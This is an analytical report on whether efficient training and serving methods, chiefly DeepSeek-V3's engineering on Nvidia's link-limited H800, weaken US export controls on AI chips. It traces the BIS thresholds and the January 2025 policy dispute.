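# Whether Efficient Algorithms Weaken Export Controls on AI Chip Interconnect and Memory

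## What the export controls limit and how engineering could weaken them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most capable AI chips to China. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the licence rules, known as export controls. BIS gave mainly military reasons for the first of these rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced computing to design weapons and speed up military decisions, and also to monitor its own citizens.

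BIS restricts AI chips according to measurable properties, such as how fast a chip calculates or how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and has never banned the sale of all AI chips. Chinese laboratories have responded by developing methods that work with slower links and less memory, and they have published many of them. Whether these methods weaken the controls depends a good deal on which property BIS limits.

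### Arithmetic, memory and links

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for multiplying them with other numbers that represent text. The text is split into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions a program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved those predictions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for calculating the adjustment.

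Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). An H100 peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 190 years, while ten thousand of them running at 40 per cent of peak would finish in about 17 days. A developer with less computing power has to train for longer or train a smaller model on less text.

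The parameters also have to be stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80. Training typically takes around 16 bytes per parameter, because the program also stores the corrections and their running averages. That comes to 1.6 terabytes, the entire memory of twenty H100s, not counting the memory needed to process text.

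Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the processor can read its memory, matters most once the model is in service. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read all the parameters in use. A smaller model of 30 billion parameters fits on one H100. Reading its 60 gigabytes at 3.35 terabytes per second takes 18 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token takes only 0.06 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

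Operators get around this by answering many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each of them. But each user also needs a KV cache, the stored intermediate results for the text the model has already read, which grows with the text. The chip has to hold this cache in memory and read it for every token. Memory size therefore limits how many users can share a chip, and memory bandwidth limits how quickly they get their answers, so doubling the chip's arithmetic capacity without improving its memory would barely help.

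This imbalance has grown for years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, even with Nvidia's move to HBM in 2016. At those rates, computing speed grows about 127-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth about 8-fold.

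Engineers have to spread a large model over many chips, which exchange results over links called the interconnect. They often split each layer across the chips in one server, and those chips exchange partial sums at every layer over short, fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink. They also give different groups of servers different shares of the training text, and the groups average their corrections over a network such as InfiniBand at the end of each training step. A mixture-of-experts model adds more traffic because each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different chips, so tokens constantly move between chips. If the links are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrive.

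### What BIS has measured

BIS has drawn its line in six different ways so far.

| Date | What BIS measured | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Computing speed together with the transfer rate between chips | Bit length × trillions of operations per second of 4,800 or more, and 600 GB/s or more |
| October 2023 | Total processing performance (TPP) and performance density; transfer rate dropped | TPP of 4,800 or more, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more. A lower band: TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
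| December 2024 | HBM sold as a component | Bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of memory stack |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 and chips that match its memory or interconnect bandwidth | Licence requirement by letter to Nvidia; no published number |
| January 2026 | TPP and total memory bandwidth, plus sales volume (Nvidia's H200) | Case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 GB/s; shipments to China and Macau of at most 50% of the product's US shipments |
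| November 2026 | Aggregate TPP that a data centre, or several linked ones, provides to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries | Licence needed above 12,000,000 |

The 2022 BIS rule did not count the links between a chip and its own memory when measuring link speed. Its test of computing speed multiplied the number of operations per second by their bit length, so a chip met the threshold with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Nvidia's A100, with 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 600 GB/s of link speed, narrowly met the thresholds for both computing speed and link speed.

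The controls applied only to chips that met both tests, one for processing power and one for link speed, so a seller could avoid them by failing one. In *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, the analyst Greg Allen describes how Nvidia slowed its chips' links, left their processing power alone, and sold them to China as the A800 and H800 until October 2023. According to *Wafer Wars*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, a slightly slower link barely changed performance in actual AI work.

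BIS came to a similar view. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it wrote that some chips outside the old limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It also dropped interconnect speed from the test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter.

That left TPP, a simplified version of the old speed measure (trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers), and a new measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips in place of a few big ones. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If the design is cut into three, each piece has a TPP of only 1,600, but the density is still 6, so all three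 pieces need a licence. If it is cut into four, each piece has a TPP of 1,200 and falls outside the control, but the buyer then has many small chips to connect. For data-centre chips in the lower band, BIS offered an exception that let exporters notify the agency and ship if it did not object within 25 days.

Nvidia also designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists early figures for the chip, unconfirmed at the time, that put its total processing performance at 2,368, below the threshold of 2,400, and its performance density at 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. The 2023 tests did not cover memory. BIS addressed it in the next three steps, beginning with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself in December 2024.

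BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls. BIS now reviews license applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, for chips up to the level of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a recent rule change cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. They appear to be describing this revision, because that reduction, a factor of 6.7, matches the ratio of the H200's TPP (about 15,800) to the H20's (2,368).

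The newest measure concerns rented computing power. BIS (2026) announced it as a way to keep companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. The threshold in the table, equal to the computing speed of about 760 H100s, comes from a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Usable compute

How much any of this costs China depends on four quantities, which multiply:

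usable compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

Aggregate compute is the number of chips a company or country has times their peak speed. Analysts often state it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed as a mixed stock of chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real job achieves. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little arithmetic a given result takes, so it doubles if a new training method reaches the same model quality with half the FLOP. Peak speed here refers to one fixed number format, so the gain from training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers also counts as algorithmic efficiency. The product of the four factors is rough because they influence one another (utilisation tends to fall as a job uses more chips) and because the same chip has different utilisation in training and serving. It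 is still accurate enough to identify what a given control reduces.

A limit on link speed lowers utilisation, the share of time that a chip's arithmetic units are busy. If a training step has 8 seconds of arithmetic followed by 2 seconds of data transfer, it lasts 10 seconds and utilisation is 80 per cent. Halving the link speed doubles the transfer time to 4 seconds, so the step takes 12 seconds and utilisation falls to 67 per cent. But engineers can rearrange the work so that the chips send one batch of results while they calculate the next. If the whole transfer happens during the arithmetic, the step takes 8 seconds on the slow-link chip, compared with 10 seconds on the fast-link chip without this overlap.

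This technique has two limits. The step still takes at least 8 seconds, because the arithmetic takes that long. And the transfer adds no time only if it takes no longer than the arithmetic. If the links were eight times slower than the original, the transfer would take 16 seconds, and so the step would take at least 16 seconds. To shorten it, engineers would have to find ways to send less data. The links that BIS allowed in 2022 were much faster than that.

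Limits on HBM can reduce both the number of AI chips a country has and how fully it can use each one. A processor is no use as an AI chip without its memory stacks, so a country that can make a million processors but can get HBM for only 300,000 has 300,000 AI chips. Software can't directly make up for that shortage. Limits on the bandwidth or size of a chip's memory mostly lower its utilisation in serving, so each chip serves fewer users and answers more slowly. Engineers can recover some of this loss with models that read fewer parameters per token or keep a smaller KV cache.

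TPP limits lower the peak speed of each chip, but a buyer can compensate by buying more chips, if more are for sale. Unlike the earlier rules, the 50 per cent cap of January 2026 and the aggregate threshold of November 2026 restrict quantity.

The ratio of two sides' usable compute is the product of four ratios, one for each factor, so a gain that multiplies both sides' compute equally leaves the ratio unchanged. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that halves the arithmetic for a given model and American laboratories adopt it, both sides double their algorithmic efficiency and the ratio stays the same. The gains don't always cancel completely, because a method for coping with slow links helps the side with slow links more, and the inventor of any method is ahead until it spreads.

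In a hypothetical example, Side A runs a million chips at 40 per cent utilisation. Side B has 100,000 chips with the same peak speed, but slow links limit them to 25 per cent utilisation.

| Stage | Side A | Side B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400,000 | 25,000 | 16 times |
| B's engineers regain the lost utilisation | 400,000 | 40,000 | 10 times |
| B alone has a method that triples algorithmic efficiency | 400,000 | 120,000 | 3.3 times |
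| A adopts the method too | 1,200,000 | 120,000 | 10 times |

Computing power is measured here in units of one chip running at full speed with the original methods. Recovering the lost utilisation gives side B 60 per cent more computing power, but side A still has ten times as much, because that is the ratio of their chips. Even if side B reached 100 per cent utilisation, which nobody does in practice, side A would still have four times as much.

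Side B still ends with 4.8 times the usable compute it started with, so it can train models that were previously out of its reach. This is the access effect, in which better efficiency lets a poorer developer reach a given capability. In the performance effect, the richer developer uses the same method to reach a higher one. Which effect matters more depends on what the controls are for. If the worry is that China's military will have a model good enough to help design a missile, the level side B reaches matters more, and a tenfold US lead is little comfort. If the aim is for the United States to stay ahead, the ratio between the two sides matters more. BIS has given both kinds of reasons. Its 2022 rule focuses mainly on weapons and surveillance, while in January 2026 it wrote of maintaining American technological superiority and keeping China's computing capabilities from exceeding those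 of the United States.

### Three claims that the debate merges

People who argue that efficient algorithms have overcome the export controls may mean any of three things, and they often use evidence for one to support another.

One claim, about utilisation, is that engineering restores the performance of a restricted chip. It is fairly easy to test by running the same job on the restricted chip and the original. The claim can be entirely true even if the engineering has little effect on the balance between two countries, as in the example.

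A much bigger claim is that engineering makes up for having fewer chips. For this to be true, the side with fewer chips needs an advantage in utilisation or algorithms about as large as its shortage, and it has to keep that advantage while the other side reads its papers. A single training run, however cheap, cannot establish this, because it doesn't show how many chips each side owns or which methods the other side already has. Much of the argument began with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory. Allen accepts that a model as good as DeepSeek's V3 can be trained on H800s alone, but he rejects the conclusion that developers no longer need huge numbers of leading chips.

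The remaining claim is that engineering closes the gap between models. The gap in model quality can be smaller or larger than the gap in chips. Quality rises slowly with computing power, so a tenfold difference in chips may produce a lag of only some months. Allen puts DeepSeek's models of January 2025 level with the best American ones of the previous summer. A laboratory with few customers can also put a larger share of its chips into one training run than a rival that has to serve millions of people, and it can learn from the rival's published methods or from the outputs of its models. The two laboratories' models may therefore be close in quality even when their total computing power is far apart. In that case the shortage of chips will affect how many experiments the laboratory can run before its next model, how many people can use the current one, and at what price and speed, none of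 which a benchmark score measures.

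## DeepSeek-V3 and the H800's slower links

Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers after the October 2022 rule, and in 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800 computes as fast as the H100 for AI work but has slower links, so this case comes close to testing the effect of limiting link speed alone.

### How Nvidia got under the limit

The 2022 limit of 600 GB/s applied to the combined bandwidth of a chip's connections, excluding those to memory, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia first got under the limit with the A800, an A100 with its NVLink slowed from 600 to 400 GB/s, AI Business reported in *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*.

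The H800 followed in 2023. Nvidia confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it but would not say exactly how it differed from the H100. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* cited a Reuters report that put the link speed at around 300 GB/s. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) later gave a firmer figure of 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s on the H100. They add that Nvidia also slowed the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for physical simulations but not for language models, which train on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

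The 400 GB/s figure includes both directions. An H800 can therefore send up to 200 GB/s to the other chips in its server, or about 160 GB/s in practice. Its PCIe connection to the rest of the server adds roughly 128 GB/s across both directions, bringing the total to a little under 600 GB/s.

Nvidia moved faster than US officials had expected. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from CSIS, the Washington think tank where Allen works, government sources say they assumed that Chinese buyers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design anything better for them. They had overlooked that Nvidia can switch off faulty parts of a finished chip by blowing small electrical fuses built into it. Nvidia used some of these fuses to slow the links on A100s. The H800 required some minor redesign.

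Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but BIS did not act until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over that year came to more than $9 billion, including some chips that few customers used for AI. CSIS cites reporting by The Information that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale. This is some evidence, independent of DeepSeek, that buyers didn't miss the faster links much, though the risks of smuggling would have deterred some of them anyway.

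In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from the test. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, cited public comments, recent technical developments and the agency's own analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. In one reply to a comment, printed with the rule, BIS says that it "retains this parameter", but the new thresholds contain no transfer rate. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold of 4,800, so Nvidia could not have brought it under that limit by slowing its links further.

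### Training without splitting layers

Slower NVLink hurts tensor parallelism most. This method splits each layer across the chips in one server, and several times per layer the chips must add up their partial results before any of them can continue.

DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism. Zhao and colleagues give the limited NVLink bandwidth as the reason. But tensor parallelism also helps a large model fit into the chips' memory, so DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. The engineers split the model's 61 layers into 16 consecutive stages and gave each stage to different chips. They discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them when needed, stored others in 8 bits, and kept the running averages of the corrections to the parameters in 16 bits instead of the usual 32. They also moved a smoothed copy of the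 parameters into the server's ordinary memory.

V3's mixture-of-experts design helped a great deal. Most of its 671 billion parameters are in experts, which are easy to spread over many chips because each is a small network that works by itself. The layers of a dense model, in which every token passes through all the parameters, have no such natural divisions, so DeepSeek's results on the H800 don't automatically carry over to other designs.

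V3's design reduces computation but requires the model to move far more data. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Zhao and colleagues put its training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the US company Meta. All but the first three of V3's layers contain 256 experts, and the model picks eight of them for each token, in addition to one that every token uses. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers. At each of these 58 layers, a token has to travel to its eight experts and the results have to return.

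The model represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which take up about 14 kilobytes at two bytes each. Sending eight copies out and eight back in each of 58 layers moves about 13 megabytes per token in the forward pass alone. DeepSeek's design therefore saves arithmetic, as every developer with few chips wants to do, but it depends heavily on the links, the part of the chip that BIS had restricted.

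### Four servers per token

V3's tokens travel over NVLink between the eight chips in a server and over InfiniBand between servers. Each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster had its own InfiniBand card that carried 50 GB/s in each direction, less than a third of the 160 GB/s that NVLink achieves in practice.

Each of DeepSeek's servers had eight network cards, which Zhao and colleagues present as compensation for the slower NVLink. Nvidia's standard H100 server also has eight network cards of the same speed, so DeepSeek's cluster was about as fast as an H100 cluster between servers and slower only within them.

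InfiniBand was the slower of the two links, and DeepSeek set out to send less data over it. If a token's eight experts are in eight different servers, the chip has to send eight copies over InfiniBand. If two of the experts are in the same server, the chip can send one copy there and have NVLink deliver it to both. In DeepSeek's system, each copy goes to the chip in the same position in the other server. The third chip in one server, for example, sends the token to the third chip in the other, which forwards it over NVLink to the chips with the right experts. With random selection, a token's eight experts would be spread across 5.3 servers on average, so this sharing alone would cut the traffic from eight copies to 5.3.

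DeepSeek then capped the number of servers per token at four by changing the model itself. For each token, V3 gives every expert a score. It adds up the two highest scores in each server, keeps the four servers with the highest totals, and picks the eight highest-scoring experts from those four. This sometimes excludes an expert the model would otherwise have chosen. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek tested this routing on smaller models before using it, but their only accuracy figure is for a different technique, 8-bit training.

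With four servers and eight experts, each copy that arrives over InfiniBand goes to two chips on average. NVLink is 3.2 times as fast, so it could deliver 3.2 copies in the time InfiniBand takes to bring in one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* points out that V3 could therefore use up to 13 experts per token (four servers times 3.2) without spending more time on communication.

The bottleneck in V3's finished design was InfiniBand, which the 2022 limit did not cover, so the four-server cap would have helped an owner of H100s almost as much. V3 sent each token to eight experts when the links could have handled 13, which left more than a third of the slowed NVLink's capacity spare. On an H100, with NVLink more than twice as fast, there would have been room for about seven copies of each token per server, where V3 needs two. However, DeepSeek chose the design knowing how fast its NVLink was,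 and it might have built something else with faster links.

### Sending and calculating at once

Even with this routing, communication took about as long as arithmetic, so without overlap the arithmetic units would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek overlapped the two with a schedule called DualPipe.

During training, each small batch of text passes forwards through the 16 stages and then backwards through them to calculate how to correct the parameters. DualPipe pairs a batch going forwards with another going backwards. It divides the work on each into steps: calculating attention (relating tokens to one another), sending tokens to their experts, doing the experts' arithmetic, and collecting the results. The chip calculates attention for one batch while the other batch's tokens are travelling, and then the two swap.

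DualPipe also shortens the gaps at the start and end of each training step, when some stages are waiting for work or have already finished. It feeds batches in from both ends of the row of stages, so work reaches all of them sooner. In DeepSeek's formulas for the idle time, this reduces one factor from 15 (one less than the number of stages) to 7 (one less than half the number). The chips have to hold two copies of the parameters, but DeepSeek had enough memory for this because it spread the experts over 64 chips.

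Zhao and colleagues report that a full training step for V3 covered about 63 million tokens and took 19.9 seconds. The chips spent 14.0 of those seconds on paired batches and 2.1 seconds waiting in the gaps. They spent most of the remaining time on batches that had no partner, at the beginning and end of the step.

### The processor blocks that do no arithmetic

The transfers may add little time, but they still use up part of the chip. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks (streaming multiprocessors, in Nvidia's terms), or 15 per cent, for communication. These blocks pass data between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy it in and out of buffers, arrange it in memory and add up the results that come back from the experts. While they do this, their matrix multiplication units, the most valuable part of an AI chip, are almost entirely idle.

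Twenty blocks was already a low number. DeepSeek's engineers wrote some of the instructions for these blocks in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's chips, and tuned the size of each transfer to disturb the other 112 blocks as little as possible. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* still describes tying up twenty blocks as a drawback, and recommends that chip makers build separate hardware to handle the transfers.

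If arithmetic limits the speed while batches are paired, and speeds up in proportion to the number of blocks, then having all 132 blocks available would cut the 14.0 seconds to 11.8 and the time for the whole step by roughly 11 per cent. This is probably too high an estimate of the time DeepSeek lost by diverting blocks from arithmetic because of the slower NVLink, since an H100 cluster with the same InfiniBand would also need blocks to forward tokens between servers and add up the results.

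### 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek ran most of V3's multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the speed of the arithmetic, and it halves the memory for anything stored that way. But it can reduce accuracy, because eight bits allow only 256 values, and a program has to scale each group of numbers to fit the range those values cover. If one number in the group is unusually large, the scaling pushes the others so close to zero that the differences between them are lost.

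DeepSeek kept these groups small so that one extreme value reduces precision only within its own group. It scaled the numbers that represent text in groups of 128, and the parameters in squares of 128 by 128. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's program therefore moves the running total to units that add in 32 bits after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the scoring of experts, at higher precision.

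To check the method, DeepSeek trained each of two smaller models twice on about a trillion tokens, once with 8-bit arithmetic and once with 16-bit. The difference in training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below 0.25 per cent. Zhao and colleagues give the models' sizes as 16 and 230 billion parameters, which makes the larger one a third the size of V3. They also write that nobody had trained a large open model in 8 bits before.

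The same technique also reduces traffic. DeepSeek's chips send tokens to the experts in 8 bits, but the results come back in 16 because V3 needs the extra precision there. Each number therefore takes three bytes for the round trip instead of four, a saving of a quarter. DeepSeek tried to improve on this with its own format, which spaces values logarithmically and, at the same size, is more accurate than ordinary 8-bit numbers. The format worked, but converting numbers to it and back would have added 50 to 100 per cent overhead to communication, so the engineers dropped it.

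The H100 and H800 have the same 8-bit arithmetic units, so the faster multiplication had nothing to do with the H800's slow links, and anyone with either chip could copy it. It helped DeepSeek get more computation out of a small number of chips.

### The training run in numbers

DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours in total. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding all earlier research and test runs. The main stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. The remaining hours were used to train the model to handle longer texts and for final tuning.

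The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives an estimate of the computation, as long as it counts only the parameters in use:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Spread over the main stage, that is 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, about 35 per cent of the H800's peak of 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers. The rule leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention. Zhao and colleagues' fuller count of 250 billion operations per token raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ and the speed to 386 trillion per second. They measured 385 trillion on the cluster, or 38.9 per cent of peak. (They also give 43.7 per cent, which includes attention arithmetic that a program can skip.) The chip-hours, the amount of text and the measured speed are therefore consistent, which leaves little room for long stoppages or hidden extra computing in the main run.

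The 38.9 per cent figure slightly overstates how fully DeepSeek used the hardware, because it compares a run that was mostly in 8 bits with the peak speed for 16 bits. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, and the same run would reach just under 20 per cent of it. The fair figure is somewhere in between, since part of the model stayed in 16 bits or more. A developer who reached 39 per cent with 16-bit numbers throughout would have used considerably more of its chips' arithmetic capacity than DeepSeek did.

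Nobody has published a run of the same model on H100s, so it's impossible to say how many days the slower NVLink added, but the available evidence suggests it was a small number. The cut was to a link with spare capacity, most transfers ran alongside the arithmetic, and setting aside blocks for communication accounted for at most about a tenth of the time. The H800 otherwise runs at full speed, and DeepSeek largely made up for the slower links by designing the model, number format and training software together around that chip. This takes a team with unusual skills, and a customer who ran existing software on H800s would probably have lost more time.

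All this assumes that DeepSeek really used H800s. CSIS notes that DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide any H100s, which it could not have bought legally. The analyst Ben Thompson argues that many of V3's techniques make sense mainly for someone with slow links, and CSIS considers this strong evidence for DeepSeek's account. Thompson is right about some of the techniques. We would expect a team with slow NVLink to do without tensor parallelism, as DeepSeek did, and DeepSeek's calculation of how many experts each token can use starts from the H800's 160 GB/s. The four-server cap is little evidence either way, because it would suit an H100 cluster as well.

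BIS banned the H800 more than a year before DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024. V3 is therefore evidence about the 2022 rule, and CSIS attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the delayed effect of that rule's flaws. V3 can't show how well the same engineers would have done with far fewer chips, or with chips that calculate more slowly.

Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips with only two layers of switches, which is cheaper and faster than the usual three. They installed just over two thousand chips because of "policy and regulatory constraints" that they don't specify. With eight times as many chips and the same utilisation, the main stage of training would have taken a week, and no routing scheme makes up for that difference.

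### Serving V3 to users

DeepSeek also ran V3 for its customers on H800s, where the users' KV caches must share memory with the parameters. V3 compresses these caches using multi-head latent attention. With ordinary attention, a model of V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per layer for each token it has read, because each of its 128 attention heads needs a key and a value of 128 numbers each. V3 stores 512 numbers per layer, from which it can reconstruct all the keys and values, and 64 more that record the token's position. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, V3's cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 4 megabytes for ordinary attention.

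Other developers also compress their caches, usually by sharing keys and values across several heads. Zhao and colleagues compare V3 with two models that do this, one from Alibaba and one from Meta. The last column multiplies their per-token figures by 100,000, about the number of tokens in a novel.

| Model | KV cache per token | KV cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB |
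| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 328 KB | 32.8 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 516 KB | 51.6 GB |

An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, the same as an H100, so this method doesn't make up for anything Nvidia removed. DeepSeek had already used it in V2, the previous model. It lets each chip serve more users or handle longer texts, which is just as useful on unrestricted chips.

Link speed matters in serving because a user is waiting. In training, a chip can process other text while a token is on its way to an expert. But when answering a user, the model can't start the next token until the previous one has passed through all 61 layers, nearly all of which send it to experts and back. The chip can work on other users' questions in the meantime, but that doesn't make this answer arrive any sooner.

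Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast V3 could generate text under ideal conditions. They assume that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts as about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each when sent and two bytes each when returned. The total is about 6 megabytes per layer, which takes 121 microseconds over InfiniBand at 50 GB/s. The chips alternate between two batches to stay busy, so each layer takes twice as long, 242 microseconds. For 61 layers, that is 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits each user to about 67 tokens per second.

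They then repeat the calculation for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a newer system that connects 72 chips at 900 GB/s in each direction, and get a ceiling of about 1,200 tokens per second. Both ceilings are theoretical, and real systems are slower, but the 18-fold difference follows from the speed of the links. The gap comes mostly from the much faster links in the next generation of hardware, which Chinese companies couldn't legally buy. Little of it comes from the 2022 rule, because an H100 cluster with the same InfiniBand would also have a ceiling of 67 tokens per second.

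DeepSeek partly worked around this as well. V3 has a small extra module that predicts one token further ahead, and the main model checks that prediction while it works on the next token. The prediction is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which lets the model generate text 1.8 times as fast. That would raise the ceiling from 67 to about 120 tokens per second, though the same module would also speed up an NVL72.

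## The January 2025 dispute over what DeepSeek showed

V3 attracted little attention outside the AI industry when DeepSeek published it in December 2024. The argument over export controls began a month later with R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further to reason step by step before answering. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent that day.

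R1 was roughly as good as o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had announced the previous September. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, o1 scored higher on 6 of the 11 benchmarks where DeepSeek reported results for both models. R1 was far cheaper to use, at $2.20 per million output tokens compared with $60 for o1. The press also reported the $5.576 million figure for training V3, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

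### The positions

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, a commentary from 29 January 2025, makes the critics' case most clearly. It argues that engineers with plenty of computing power have little reason to economise, while DeepSeek's engineers could not improve their model by buying more and had to find more efficient methods. The controls may therefore be speeding up China's progress: "Scarcity fosters innovation." Brookings also expects China to make its own leading chips eventually, and to have the efficient methods as well by then. It acknowledges that the argument depends on DeepSeek's cost figures being true.

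Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, had reached a similar view of the cause two days earlier by looking at the engineering. He thought DeepSeek would have used a larger cluster and skipped much of the optimisation if it had had H100s. (Thompson calls the restricted property "memory bandwidth", but Nvidia slowed the links between chips and did not change the memory.) He was less sure about policy. He thought control over chips was more important because the United States was losing its lead in software, which it can't embargo. But the early controls seemed to him to have produced methods that would also help Huawei's chips, and he disliked a strategy of holding rivals back instead of out-competing them.

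Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. His main argument was that AI companies reinvest the savings from better methods. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company with $100 million to spend still spends it all and gets a better model. Each chip then does more, so it matters more who has the most chips. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting that many.

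The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, also defended the controls in *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025). It describes the controls as a limit on China's total compute, which a single good model does not change. It compares efficient training to a trick that lets cars go ten times farther on the same fuel, which would make large oil reserves more valuable.

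RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) blamed gaps in the controls: the H800, smuggling, slow updates, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's production of AI chips for Huawei. CSIS agreed about the gaps and added that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone who wanted them, so each chip that China didn't get went to another customer, usually an American one. At least while the shortage lasts, this weakens Brookings' complaint that the controls cost American companies sales.

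### What the 5.6 million dollars paid for

Much of the shock came from comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million, the assumed rent on chips for V3's official training, with the billions that American AI companies spend on their whole operations. A fairer comparison is with the cost of training a single American model. Amodei writes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, it cost about four to nine times as much as V3.

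Some people doubted even the $5.6 million figure. Epoch AI found it plausible because the chips would have needed to run at only 23 per cent of their 8-bit peak, which is a modest rate. DeepSeek's own measurements give just under 20 per cent; Epoch AI's figure is higher because it assumed a slower version of the H800. Epoch AI finds it more puzzling that the run cost so much than that it cost so little.

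R1's training came on top of that, and DeepSeek didn't report in its R1 paper how much computing it took. Epoch AI estimated the amount from the training method, in which the model writes many answers to each question and is then adjusted towards those that score well. With about 8,000 steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, the model would write about 2 trillion tokens. Epoch AI counts eight operations per parameter in use for each token, more than the usual six, because V3's attention needs a lot of arithmetic. That gives 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of V3's total, at a cost of about $1 million.

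The number of questions per step is a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work, so the result could easily be off by a factor of two. In the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspect that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's computing because the figure would reveal more chips than it admits to. That is possible, but Epoch AI calculates that for this stage to cost as much as V3's main training, the chips would have had to run at about 5 per cent of their peak, which it considers unrealistic.

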